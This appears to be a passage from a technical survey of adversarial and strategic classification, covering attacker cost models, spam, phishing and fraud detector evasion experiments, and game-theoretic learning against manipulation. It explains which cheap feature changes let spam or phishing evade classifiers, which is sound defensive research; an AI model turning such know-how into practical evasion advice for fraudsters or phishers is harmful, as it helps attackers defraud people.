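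A learner who chooses vocabulary size by ordinary cross-validation, which tests on unaltered data, will therefore tend to choose too few features. The experiment does not show how many more to use, because that depends on the attackers' budgets and the substitutions they can make.

Li and Vorobeychik also tried giving the filter one feature for each class, so that "money" and "cash" count as the same word. On the Enron data, this change often did significantly better than Brückner and Scheffer's game-theoretic method. It did poorly by comparison on Ling-spam, where an ordinary support vector machine already had a fairly low error rate. The approach also requires the learner to guess the classes in advance, and spammers can invent new spellings.

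### Other ways to measure distance

Strategic classification papers more often use straight-line (Euclidean) distance. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* calls it by far the most common choice, and notes that some researchers square it. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) multiplies the distance by a fixed cost per unit of movement.

When the cost is straight-line distance, the attacker changes every feature in proportion to its weight, because the shortest route to a linear boundary is perpendicular to it. The fraudster facing weights of 3 and 2 would change the first feature by about 1.38 and the second by about 0.92, instead of changing only one as under the linear cost. Such an attack is hard to imagine against a spam filter, where it would mean adding a small fraction of each of thousands of words.

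Squaring the distance lowers the cost of small changes relative to large ones. If the attacker only wants a benign label, this does not alter where they move, provided that the learner adjusts the budget to match, since a limit of 2 on distance is the same as a limit of 4 on squared distance. The shape of the cost matters more if the attacker also values distance from the boundary. For yes-or-no features, squared distance equals the number of features changed, which is the same as Lowd and Meek's uniform cost.

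A cost matrix M lets the cost of a change differ between features and depend on which features change together. The cost is √(δᵀMδ), where δ = x′ − x_A. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, explain that the diagonal entries set the relative cost of changing each feature, while the off-diagonal entries describe how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. For example, a matrix could describe synonyms. If "money" and "cash" have diagonal entries of 1 and the entry linking them is 0.9, deleting "money" costs 1, but replacing it with "cash" costs only about 0.45. Deleting both words from an email that contains them costs about 1.95.

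All these distances are symmetric, so a change costs as much as its reversal. One-sided costs drop this assumption. In Shrivastava and colleagues' model, each feature has a cost per unit of increase, and decreases cost nothing. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) also lets people worsen their outcome at no cost, whereas *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) makes the cost of doing so infinite. The two assumptions usually lead to the same behaviour, since nobody gains by looking worse. If a classifier rewarded cost-free decreases, everyone could get the label they want at no cost, so Shrivastava and colleagues consider only classifiers that never reward a decrease.

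Hardt and colleagues rely on the cost being separable, which means it has the form max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}, where c₂ depends only on where the person ends up and c₁ only on where they started. In their school example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going from 100 to 50 costs nothing. For separable costs, they give an efficient way to learn a classifier that is nearly as good as possible. For some symmetric costs, they prove that even coming reasonably close to the best classifier is NP-hard.

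A symmetric cost cannot be separable unless it is always zero. If staying put is free and moving from one state to another costs something, the separable formula makes moving back free. This suits applicants who buy books, but not spammers with different products. A watch seller and a pharmacy would each lose money by sending the other's email, but a separable cost has to make at least one of these changes free.

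The last common assumption is the triangle inequality, which means that changing an instance in two steps never costs less than making the same change directly. Squared distance violates it, since one move of length 2 costs 4, while two moves of length 1 in the same direction cost 2 in total.

| Cost | Symmetric | Sum of separate feature costs | Triangle inequality | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
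| Linear | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Equivalence-class | no | no, features in a class interact | no | no |
| Straight-line | yes | no | yes | no |
| Squared straight-line | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cost matrix, as above | yes | no | yes | no |
| One-sided linear | no | yes | yes | only with one feature |
| Difference between two prices | no | not in general | yes | yes |

The triangle inequality can matter when an applicant faces several tests in turn and incurs a cost for each change, but not when a spammer's loss depends only on the final email. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) adds up the costs of successive moves and allows quadratic costs defined by a matrix. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), where the cost is straight-line distance, some applicants can pass two tests at lower cost by making a change between them than by meeting both requirements at once.

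### Costs in money and time

Distances are especially awkward for tables that mix categories and numbers, such as bank transactions. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask how far an Android phone is from an iPhone, and whether raising a payment from $200 to $201 is a small enough change to count. They argue that neither question matters much to a fraudster, who cares what the change will cost and what the transaction will bring in. Their model therefore prices each change in dollars and adds up the prices. It doesn't require symmetry or the triangle inequality, because an increase may cost more than a decrease, and a change made in stages may cost more or less than the same change made at once.

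For a set of about 600,000 card transactions, researchers estimated that a fraudster could disguise the type of device for $0.10, register a new email address for $0.20, and buy a different type of card on a darknet market for $20. An attacker with a budget of $10, enough for the device and email changes but not a new card, evaded detection in 45% of cases, averaged over three kinds of classifier. With a budget of $30, which also covers the card, the figure was 57%. Against one of the classifiers, a neural network called TabNet, the attacks made an average profit of $125.

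The prices are rough estimates for hypothetical scenarios. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower limit on each price, because a system that resists an attack at one price will also resist it at a higher price. They still regard having to estimate costs, budgets and gains as the main weakness of their approach.

Prices can also depend on the classifier. Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets*, model applicants who buy improvements, such as test preparation, from competing sellers. The applicants buy only what raises their score most per dollar, as Lowd and Meek's result implies, so a seller who charges more per point sells nothing. In equilibrium, each feature's price is proportional to its weight in the classifier. Every feature then gives the same score per dollar, so the prediction that people will change only one feature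 no longer holds. The model assumes that sellers have no production costs and do not undercut each other to the point where prices collapse. These assumptions may not fit a darknet market very well. Alhanouti and colleagues consider slower effects. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell in later years, and families spent more on essay coaching and other activities.

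The attacker's cost can also be measured in time. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, reason that most phishing sites last only a few days, so a change that takes weeks is of little use. Each of their 30 features has three levels (suspicious, neutral and legitimate), and attackers may move only towards the legitimate end. Moving up one level costs 1 if the operator can make the change within a day and 4 if it takes several weeks. Moving the site's security certificate from suspicious to legitimate therefore costs 2, while doing the same for the age of the domain costs 8.

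Researchers trained four types of classifier on part of a set of 11,055 websites and calculated the exact minimum cost of evasion for 300 phishing sites that all four had detected. Accuracy on unaltered data ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median cost of evasion was 2 for every classifier. Three low-cost features accounted for more than 80% of the edits in these minimum-cost attacks. When the researchers doubled the cost of changing such features, the median for the one classifier they tested doubled to 4, and the attacks still mainly changed the same three features.

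Removing most of the features that were easy to change did not help much while one of them remained. With eight features, most of them hard to change, nearly every attack began with the certificate and the median was still 2. Evasion became impossible for some sites only when the researchers also barred attackers from making the hard-to-change features look fully legitimate. Three of the classifiers then resisted 17% to 19% of attacks, while the fourth, logistic regression, still failed every time.

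Allagan and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier matters less than the cost of changing its features. Their supporting cost-floor theorem is almost true by definition. If at least half of the detected sites can evade a classifier with one change of the lowest possible cost, the median cost of evasion cannot be higher than that. A different classifier might let fewer sites evade it this way, for example by giving less weight to low-cost features, and none of the four classifiers was trained against attackers. The data are also old and omit many signals that current detectors use. The experiment is still good evidence that ordinary training puts a lot of weight on features that attackers can fake at low cost.

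Plain distances are still used for tabular data too. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) limits how far the attacker can change any single feature and treats every feature as changeable. Under such a limit, altering all the features counts as no greater a distance than altering one by the same amount. This distance is easy to compute, but few fraudsters could change their card, phone, address and spending as easily as their phone alone.

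It is unclear how much assuming the wrong cost harms the learner. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* proves that for any two different cost matrices, there are data on which a linear classifier that is perfect under one may do no better than guessing under the other. The theorem concerns the worst possible data and lets honest people respond as well. The experiments are more reassuring. Li and colleagues trained a spam filter against attackers with an exponential cost, and it still worked well against attackers with a quadratic one. Hardt and colleagues used a rough estimate of spammers' lost revenue to filter fake reviews on a Brazilian social network. Their classifier did better than a standard support vector machine even when the estimate was far off and the spammers adapted only a little.

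## The attacker's gain when only the label matters

Whether an edit is worth its cost depends on what the attacker gains by getting past the filter. With a label payoff, the attacker gains the same fixed amount from every email that passes and nothing from one that is blocked.

### Three ways to write the trade-off

Early models of evasion, including Lowd and Meek's, have the attacker minimise cost subject to a benign label:

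minimise c(x′, x_A) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0

This attacker has no limit on effort and will send even a blank email that sells nothing, if that is the easiest way to get past the classifier. In the earlier one-feature example, the attackers who start at 5, 6 and 8 would all get past every threshold. The learner would then make at least three errors, because it would either miss all three attackers or flag everything and block all three legitimate instances.

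Li and Vorobeychik therefore add the cost budget, B:

minimise c(x′, x_A) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0 and c(x′, x_A) ≤ B

If no instance meets both conditions, the attacker sends the ideal instance x_A. Other papers drop both constraints and give the attacker a value V for passing:

maximise V·[f(x′) ≤ 0] − c(x′, x_A)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not.

An attacker with a budget of B and an attacker with a value of V behave the same if B = V. Suppose the filter blocks the ideal instance, and let c* be the lowest cost of any instance that passes. The attacker with a value gets 0 by sending the ideal instance and V − c* by sending an instance that passes at cost c*. Every other choice is worse because it either costs something without passing or costs more than c*. This attacker therefore evades the filter if c* is below V and sends the ideal instance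 if c* is above V. The attacker with a budget evades if c* is at most B. The two can differ only when c* = V, where the attacker with a value is indifferent.

Papers break this tie differently. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent person stays put, while Shrivastava and colleagues assume that they move. Exact ties are rare when features are continuous, but common when every word costs 1. Only the size of V relative to the costs matters, since doubling V and every cost leaves behaviour unchanged. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so their V is 2, whereas *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* sets it to 1.

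A learner who doesn't know V can work out how many attackers would evade at each budget. Allagan and colleagues did this for their phishing detectors. With all 30 features available, about 31% of the detected sites could evade for a cost of 1, and at least half for a cost of 2. Under a label payoff, these are also the shares of attackers who would evade if passing were worth slightly more than 1 or 2.

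### When one budget is not enough

The value of passing may differ between attackers. Kireev and colleagues point out that a fraudster gains far more from a $2,000 transaction than from a $200 one. If the gain from each transaction is fixed, the fraudster's budget for disguising it is that gain minus the smallest profit they will accept. A fraudster who wants at least $20 would spend up to $180 on disguising the smaller transaction and up to $1,980 on the larger one. The equivalence between value and budget still holds for each attacker separately. But Kireev and colleagues found that training a classifier against a common budget can make it less robust to fraudsters who spend more on more valuable transactions. Training against these profit-seeking fraudsters worked well against both them and fraudsters with a common budget.

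A budget is harder to use if the attacker's gain depends on the edit itself. Suppose a fraudster can get a $2,000 transaction past the detector by reducing it to $500 or by buying a new card for $20. Reducing the amount costs nothing, but the fraudster gets only $500, compared with $1,980 after buying the card. A learner who looks only for the cheapest evasion will wrongly predict the smaller transaction, unless the modification cost includes the $1,500 of lost revenue.

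The risk of an audit has a similar effect. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that can inspect applicants after they respond and has a separate chance of detecting each faked feature. Suppose passing is worth 20 to someone who escapes detection and −30 to someone caught, and each faked feature has a 10% chance of detection. Faking one feature has an expected gain of 15 before costs. Faking two raises the chance of detection to 19% and lowers the expected gain to 10.5. The applicant may therefore prefer to fake one feature even when faking two would cost less. Without audits, the model reduces to the usual one, in which passing has a fixed value.

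A learner who only needs to know who can evade can ignore the exact costs. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, use a graph with an edge from each instance to every instance its owner could switch to. If we draw an edge wherever the cost is below V, the graph shows who can get the label they want. It doesn't show which of several acceptable instances an attacker will choose, so the model needs a separate rule for that choice.

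### Stay put or move to the boundary

Under a label payoff, the attacker's only sensible choices are to send the ideal instance or the one that passes with the least sacrifice. Lowering the score gains the attacker nothing unless the label changes. A spammer who lowers an email's score from 2 to 0.5, for example, has weakened the sales pitch, and the email is still blocked.

If features are continuous, the lowest-cost passing instance lies exactly on the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker chose an instance with a score below zero. The score is positive at the ideal instance, so it must equal zero somewhere on the straight line between the two. That point also passes, and it has a lower cost because it is closer to the ideal instance. The argument requires a score that changes continuously and a cost that rises along the line. It fails for words, which the spammer can only add or remove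 whole. In the invented spam filter, adding "meeting" and "agenda" took the score from 2 to −0.5 because no combination of those two words would bring it to exactly zero.

For a linear classifier, the highest score from which an attacker can still evade, which we can call the reach, has a simple formula.

| Modification cost | Reach |
|---|---|
| Linear, with aᵢ per unit of feature i | V times the largest \|wᵢ\|/aᵢ |
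| Straight-line distance | V‖w‖ |
| λ/2 times squared distance | √(2V/λ) ‖w‖ |

The linear formula comes from Shrivastava and colleagues. The squared-distance formula generalises the "manipulation buffer" in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026), where V is 1. Quadrupling V quadruples the reach under the first two costs, but only doubles it under squared distance.

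Attackers who score above the reach stay put, and the filter catches them. Those who score between zero and the reach lower their scores to zero. Those who already pass have no reason to change. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* derives the same three cases for people facing a threshold on a single score.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that under this behaviour, if people respond at all, the distribution of their features must be discontinuous, with a pile of people on the boundary and an empty region just on the wrong side of it. The discontinuity remains even when people have different costs. Yet in credit-score data from 2003, when 620 was a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, the distribution looks continuous. The distribution of scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at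 the cutoffs until the state reformed grading in 2012, but that was because teachers were adjusting the marks. The teachers knew the cutoff and could set the score exactly, as the model assumes, while few borrowers or pupils can do either.

In a spam filter, the empty region would still contain the legitimate emails that the filter blocks by mistake, because legitimate senders don't change their emails to evade it. If all spammers had the same reach, every email with a score between zero and the reach would be legitimate, because any spammer who started there would have changed their email enough to pass. Emails that the filter only just blocks would then be less likely to be spam than emails that only just pass.

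### The jump in the learner's objective

A slight change to the classifier can make the attacker's response jump, because the attacker chooses between staying and moving. In the one-feature example, attackers can move by at most 2. At a threshold of 2.99, the attacker at 5 cannot evade, so it stays there and scores 2.01. If the learner raises the threshold to 3.01, the same attacker moves to 3.01 and scores 0.

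This matters most for training with a surrogate loss. Without attackers, the hinge loss changes gradually as the threshold moves. With this attacker, the total hinge loss jumps from 2.01 to 2.99 between the two thresholds. At a threshold of 2.99, the attacker at 5 contributes no loss, so the slope of the total doesn't show that raising the threshold slightly would let this attacker through. Past the jump, the attacker contributes a constant loss of 1. Levanon and Rosenfeld proposed their strategic hinge because of this flat stretch.

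Even in ordinary classification, the 0/1 loss jumps whenever an instance changes label. Alhanouti and colleagues count the attacker's discontinuous response as a separate obstacle, because standard surrogate losses smooth the label but not the attacker's movement. According to *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, a learner that updates after each new instance may also cycle indefinitely and make an unlimited number of errors, even when some classifier would make none.

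### The 2004 spam model

In their spam experiments, Dalvi and colleagues gave the two players these utilities:

| Filter's label | True label | Attacker's utility | Learner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 0 | 1 |
| Malicious | Benign | 0 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |
| Benign | Malicious | 20 | −1 |
| Benign | Benign | 0 | 1 |

The spammer gains 20 by turning a blocked email into one that passes, so V is 20. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, blocking an email is worthwhile for the learner only if the probability that it is spam exceeds about 85% (odds of 5.5 to 1). With a penalty of 1,000, the probability has to exceed 99.8%.

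The score of their naive Bayes filter is the log odds of spam minus the logarithm of the required odds, so it is positive exactly when the filter blocks the email. The attacker's problem is then to lower this score to zero as cheaply as possible. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum-cost camouflage and write it as an integer programme:

minimise Σ Wᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ subject to Σ Gᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ ≥ f(x_A)

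Here δᵢᵥ is 1 if the attacker changes feature i to the value v, and 0 otherwise. Wᵢᵥ is the cost of that change, and Gᵢᵥ is how much it lowers the score. The attacker can change each feature to at most one new value.

Unlike an attacker with continuous features, this one can't always minimize the cost by choosing the edits with the best ratio of effect to cost. Suppose the score has to fall by 3. One edit lowers it by 2 at a cost of 2, another by 3 at a cost of 4, and a third by 2 at a cost of 3. The first edit has the best ratio, but it isn't enough by itself, and adding another brings the total cost to at least 5. The second edit is enough by itself and costs only 4. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues round the effects to whole numbers and build a table of the lowest cost of each possible reduction, one feature at a time. The result is approximate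 but can be as precise as the user wants.

The attacker uses the camouflage only if it costs less than V, and otherwise sends the original email. Many emails do not require the full calculation. If the linear reach from the table above, which is the best ratio of effect to cost multiplied by V, is less than the score, no set of edits costing less than V can change the label.

### A filter that expects camouflage

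The learner responds by predicting what spam will look like after this attacker has edited it. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the training data are unaltered and that every spammer plays the optimal strategy against ordinary naive Bayes. The new probability that a spam email looks like x′ is the total probability of all the original spam emails that spammers would turn into x′, plus the original probability of x′ itself if a spammer with that email would leave it alone. A spammer would leave it alone if it already passes the filter or if camouflage would cost too much.

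Suppose plain "cheap viagra" emails make up 5% of spam, and spammers camouflage them by adding "meeting" and "agenda". An ordinary filter lets the camouflaged version through because hardly any spam originally contained all four words. The aware filter is built on the assumption that spammers will switch to the camouflaged version, which would then make up at least 5% of spam, so it blocks that version. The same assumption implies that no spammer sends the plain version any more, so the filter would classify an undisguised offer of cheap viagra as legitimate and let it through.

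Computing these probabilities exactly would mean checking every possible original email. Dalvi and colleagues reduce the work by proving that if x′ is the best camouflage for some email, it is also the best camouflage for any email partway between the two. A search can therefore begin with the emails that differ from x′ by one edit. Adding up the probabilities of those the attacker would change into x′ gives a lower limit on the first part, which was accurate enough in their experiments.

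They tested the filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails sent to the list. The simulated spammers could add words at a cost of 1 per word or 0.1 per character, or replace words with synonyms from a dictionary database at a cost of 1 each. The paper describes V = 20 as allowing 20 added words, but its rule that the cost must be below V would allow only 19.

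| Spammers' edits | Filter | Missed, penalty 10 | Missed, penalty 100 | Missed, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Naive Bayes | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words | Naive Bayes | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words | Aware | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Added words, priced by length | Naive Bayes | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Added words, priced by length | Aware | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 | 413 | 414 |
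| Synonyms | Aware | 164 | 196 | 229 |

When spammers added words, all of their emails got past naive Bayes, while the aware filter missed about as many as naive Bayes had missed before the spammers adapted. Swapping in synonyms hurt naive Bayes less, but the aware filter recovered less of the loss, possibly because synonym swaps vary from one email to the next, whereas spammers who add words all choose the same few.

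Naive Bayes blocked two legitimate emails at a penalty of 10 and one at the higher penalties. The aware filter blocked none, except for one when the attacker used synonyms at a penalty of 10. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the aware filter treats unaltered spam as unlikely, so it clears some legitimate emails that naive Bayes would block. At a penalty of 1,000, the counts above give an average utility per email of 0.54 for naive Bayes on unaltered spam and 0.89 for the aware filter against added words. Nearly all of the difference comes from the one legitimate email that naive Bayes blocked.

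These results show how much a learner can gain by predicting the attacker's move correctly. In the test, every spammer made exactly the edits the filter was designed for, and none adapted to the new filter. A spammer who learned of the change could go back to sending the plain viagra email.

### Why repeated play went in circles

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides continue for several rounds. After each round, the attacker fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and found the best edits against that model. The learner then updated its filter to expect those edits. When spammers could only add words, the learner's average utility kept alternating between two values.

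This happened because the value of innocent words changed from round to round. Suppose "meeting" occurs mostly in legitimate email, so spammers add it to theirs. The word then occurs in a lot of spam, and it no longer helps an email pass a model trained on the edited emails. Spammers stop using it, so in the next round it again occurs mostly in legitimate email and becomes useful as camouflage. The aware filter still did better than naive Bayes in every round.

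Part of the trouble is that each new model was trained only on the latest emails, without the spam from two rounds before in which "meeting" had been common. But retraining can fail more generally. A classifier is stable if it is the best one for the data that people produce in response to it, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when people have a label payoff, stable classifiers can cease to exist if a randomly chosen share of people, however small, do not respond at all. A learner who predicts the response before committing to a classifier avoids this cycle, because the best choice need not be stable.

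### Applicants with the same payoff

In strategic classification, an applicant has the same payoff as the spammer, V·[accepted] − cost, with acceptance in place of a benign label. The learner's problem is different because some applicants are qualified.

Levanon and Rosenfeld cover several kinds of people with one formula by letting each person have a preferred label. The three main cases differ only in what the benign or qualified people do:

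| Model | Malicious or unqualified | Benign or qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion game | Want a benign label | Stay put |
| Strategic classification | Want a benign label | Want a benign label |
| Pure adversary | Want a benign label | Want a malicious label |

With two labels, a malicious sender has only one wrong label to aim for, so the same instances evade in all three models if the budgets are equal. With more labels, the models would differ more. Ehrenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic and gains more from some misreadings than from others.

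When qualified applicants change their features to get accepted, the learner is right to accept them. Hutton and colleagues note that strategic behaviour therefore harms the learner only when the applicant is unqualified. In Ehrenberg and colleagues' terms, qualified applicants cooperate with the system. A learner can take advantage of this by making the test harder and relying on qualified applicants to change their features enough to pass.

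Shrivastava and colleagues prove that making any linear classifier stricter by exactly the reach cancels the effect of gaming completely. Everyone the original classifier would have accepted can meet the new standard, and nobody else can, so the decisions after people respond are the same as the original decisions without any response. In the one-feature example, the threshold of 4.5, which made no errors on the raw data, becomes 2.5. The new threshold also makes no errors if everyone can move, because the benign instance at 4 can reach it and the malicious instance at 5 cannot.

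This accuracy places a burden on qualified applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared the standard model with a broad class of models in which nobody puts more effort into changing their features than acceptance is worth to them. Of the best classifiers under each model, the one for the standard model burdens qualified people the most. If many applicants respond imperfectly, a less strict classifier would be more accurate and burden them less.

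The shift also requires everyone to have the same reach. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* considers programmes that admit people whose predicted benefit is above a threshold, and allows the cost of changing features to differ between groups. Suppose V and ‖w‖ are both 1 and the cost is λ/2 times squared distance. A group with λ = 2 has a reach of 1, while a group with λ = 8 has a reach of 0.5. Raising the threshold by 1 cancels the effect of gaming in the first group but rejects people in the second who had cleared the old threshold by less than 0.5. Raising it by only 0.5 classifies the second group correctly but admits people from the first who were up to 0.5 below the old threshold. The evasion game is the extreme case, in which legitimate senders have a reach of zero and any extra strictness can block them.

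## The attacker's gain when distance from the boundary matters

An attacker with a label payoff stops editing at the decision boundary, where a small mistake about the classifier can get the instance blocked. An attacker who wants to be safer can move the instance further into the benign region, at a higher modification cost.

One reason an attacker may want this margin is that it is uncertain about the classifier. An attacker who cannot see a filter can train a substitute, design an attack on it, and hope the attack also works on the real filter. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares two such attackers. One makes the smallest change that flips the substitute's label. The other makes the substitute as confident as possible in the wrong label, within a limit on the size of the change. According to the paper, researchers widely agree that higher-confidence attacks are more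 likely to transfer, but they require larger edits.

An attacker may also gain from moving further past the boundary because some defences run an approximate or randomised version of the classifier, which may label an instance close to the boundary differently each time. In an example from *DNNShield* (2022), a slightly altered image fools a classifier with a confidence of 4.18 (measured in standard deviations). Raising the confidence to 12 takes more distortion, but people still can't see it, and existing defences of this kind do not stop the attack. Beyond 12, the distortion grows quickly.

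Retraining has a similar effect to noise. A spammer may use one template for weeks, during which the provider may retrain the filter and move the boundary slightly. An email exactly on the old boundary could easily end up on the spam side of the new one.

Some attackers may only want to cross the boundary by a fixed margin. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) studies attacks on programs that detect manipulated images, and counts an attack as successful only if the wrong label outscores the right one by more than a chosen amount. This is still a label payoff, but with the boundary moved further into the benign region. Under a boundary payoff, the attacker always gains from a lower score.

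### One objective for both payoffs

Li and Vorobeychik describe both kinds of attacker with a single objective, which the attacker minimises:

β·r(f(x′)) + η·c(x′, x_A)

The function r never decreases as the score rises, so a lower score is at least as good for the attacker. The weight β sets the importance of looking benign, and η sets the importance of staying close to the ideal instance. Only their ratio affects behaviour. Setting β to 0 and requiring a benign label within a cost limit gives the budget model.

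Their second model balances evasion cost and success by setting r(f) to min(0, f). If η is 1, the attacker's problem is

minimise β·min(0, f(x′)) + c(x′, x_A)

The attacker gains nothing from lowering the score while the instance is still blocked. Once the score is below zero, each further point of reduction is worth β. (Li and Vorobeychik set β to 1 and use the cost function to set the balance between gain and cost, which is equivalent.) The model has no separate reward for getting through, so an email that scores −0.01 is worth almost nothing to the spammer even though the filter delivers it. A more realistic payoff might also include a fixed reward for getting through.

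This objective is hard to minimise because it can have two separate low points, one at the ideal instance and one in the benign region. Li and Vorobeychik therefore replace min(0, f) with f:

minimise β·f(x′) + c(x′, x_A)

The new objective is never lower than the original, and the two are equal wherever the score is zero or negative. If the features are continuous, the score is convex and the cost is strictly convex, the new objective has only one solution. The model predicts that the attacker will send that solution if its score is negative, and the ideal instance otherwise. Li and Vorobeychik prove that this relaxation finds the attacker's best choice under the original objective whenever that choice has a negative score.

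### An example with two features

Suppose the score is f = x₁ + x₂ − 2, the ideal instance is (3, 2), and the cost is squared straight-line distance. The ideal instance scores 3, so the classifier blocks it. The nearest point on the boundary is (1.5, 0.5), about 2.12 away. An attacker who only wants a benign label and has a distance budget above 2.12 moves there and stops.

With the relaxed boundary payoff, the attacker moves to (3, 2) − (β/2)(1, 1). The score there is 3 − β, so the attacker crosses the boundary once β exceeds 3. The table compares the cost of this move with the attacker's gain from it under the exact objective.

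| β | Instance after the move | Score | Gain | Cost | Exact best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | stay |
| 4 | (1, 0) | −1 | 4 | 8 | stay |
| 6 | (0, −1) | −3 | 18 | 18 | either |
| 8 | (−1, −2) | −5 | 40 | 32 | move |

The gain exceeds the cost only when β is above 6. When β is between 3 and 6, the relaxation predicts an evasion that would leave the attacker worse off than sending the ideal instance. The relaxation makes this error because it also rewards the attacker for lowering the score from 3 to 0, which gains the attacker nothing under the exact objective.

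The example is an exception to Li and Vorobeychik's claim that, in the convex case, their procedure always returns either the best evasion or, if no evasion is worth its cost, the original instance. Their theorem covers only cases in which evading is the attacker's best choice, and here the best choice is to stay. To correct for this, the learner should solve the relaxed problem and then predict a move only if β·f(x′) + c(x′, x_A) is negative. Without this check, the learner prepares for some attacks that a rational attacker would not make.

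The exact payoff and the label payoff also predict different patterns of scores. Under the exact payoff, for any linear classifier with squared distance as the cost, moving is worthwhile only if the attacker's score can end up at least as far below zero as it started above. Attackers therefore leave a gap on both sides of the boundary instead of gathering on it.

Attackers whose ideal instance already passes the classifier would also gain by lowering its score further. Li and Vorobeychik assume that these attackers leave the instance unchanged. That assumption is natural when the payoff depends only on the assigned label, but it doesn't follow when the payoff depends on distance from the boundary.

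The choice of payoff also affects the learner's surrogate loss. At β = 8 the attacker's hinge loss is 6, compared with 1 at the boundary, although each counts as one error.

### Score and distance

A low score is not the same as a large distance from the boundary. For a linear classifier, the distance is the score divided by ‖w‖. In the example, the ideal instance has a score of 3 but a distance of 3/√2, or about 2.12.

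Now suppose the learner doubles every number in the classifier, so that f = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4. The boundary, labels and distances stay the same, but every score doubles. An attacker with β = 4, who previously stayed at (3, 2), now moves to (−1, −2), because each step lowers the score by twice as much. Conversely, the learner could discourage evasion by scaling every number down by the same factor, without changing the label of any unaltered email.

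This prediction makes sense only if the attacker cares about the score itself, perhaps because a filter publishes it. An attacker worried about noise should care about distance. If random noise with standard deviation σ affects each feature, an instance on a linear boundary has a 50% chance of landing on the malicious side. At a distance of σ the chance is about 16%, and at 2σ it is about 2%. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses the same link between distance and noise to guess whether a particular item was in a classifier's training data.

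If the attacker in the example values distance instead of score, evasion is worthwhile only when β exceeds about 8.5, no matter how the learner scales the weights. In a neural network, the score can change quickly in one place and slowly in another, so of two instances, the one with the lower score may be closer to the boundary.

The noise calculation also suggests that additional distance should become less valuable as the attacker moves away from the boundary. Going from 0 to σ prevents many more blocked emails than going from 2σ to 3σ. Li and Vorobeychik's payoff instead assigns the same value to every point below zero.

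### The Stackelberg prediction game

Brückner and Scheffer let the modeller choose how the attacker values the score. Their game has one learner and one opponent, who stands for all senders of email, legitimate and abusive. With slightly simplified notation, the learner's cost is

Σᵢ aᵢ l(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

and the senders' cost is

Σᵢ bᵢ g(f(x′ᵢ)) + (ρ/2n) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is one of n original emails and x′ᵢ is that email after its sender has edited it. The learner's loss is l, as before, and g is the senders' loss from a high score. The weights aᵢ and bᵢ set how much each email matters to the two players, so an important business email can count for more than a newsletter. The last term of the learner's cost function is the regulariser. A large ρ penalises editing heavily.

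The learner has to find the classifier with the lowest cost after the senders have minimised theirs. Nested problems like this are NP-hard in general, even when every formula is linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoid much of the difficulty by requiring g to be smooth and convex and by letting features take any value. Each sender's cost then has a single lowest point, where its derivative is zero:

bᵢ g′(f(x′ᵢ)) w + (ρ/n)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) = 0

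Rearranging this equation shows that the change to each email is a multiple of w:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, where τᵢ = −(n bᵢ/ρ) g′(f(xᵢ) + τᵢ‖w‖²)

All senders therefore move in the same direction, straight across the boundary, and the number τᵢ says how far each one goes. The new score is f(xᵢ) + τᵢ‖w‖². Instead of searching through every possible edited email, the learner can minimise

Σᵢ aᵢ l(f(xᵢ) + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

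over w and all the τᵢ, subject to the equation for each τᵢ. The nested problem has become a single optimisation programme with one additional number per email. It is generally not convex, so standard software finds a solution that is the best among its neighbours but may not be the best overall.

Words are either present in an email or absent, so Brückner and Scheffer combine them into continuous features and measure distance in the new space. They assume that every point in that space corresponds to some email. The mathematics depends on this assumption, which gives spammers more freedom than they really have.

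### Three kinds of sender

The simplest choice for the senders' loss is linear, g(z) = z, so each extra point of score adds the same amount to the loss. If all emails matter equally to the senders, every score then falls by ‖w‖²/ρ, which we call κ. The same happens in Li and Vorobeychik's relaxation with a squared cost, with ρ = 2/β. In the two-feature example, β = 8 corresponds to ρ = 0.25, and the attacker again ends up at (−1, −2).

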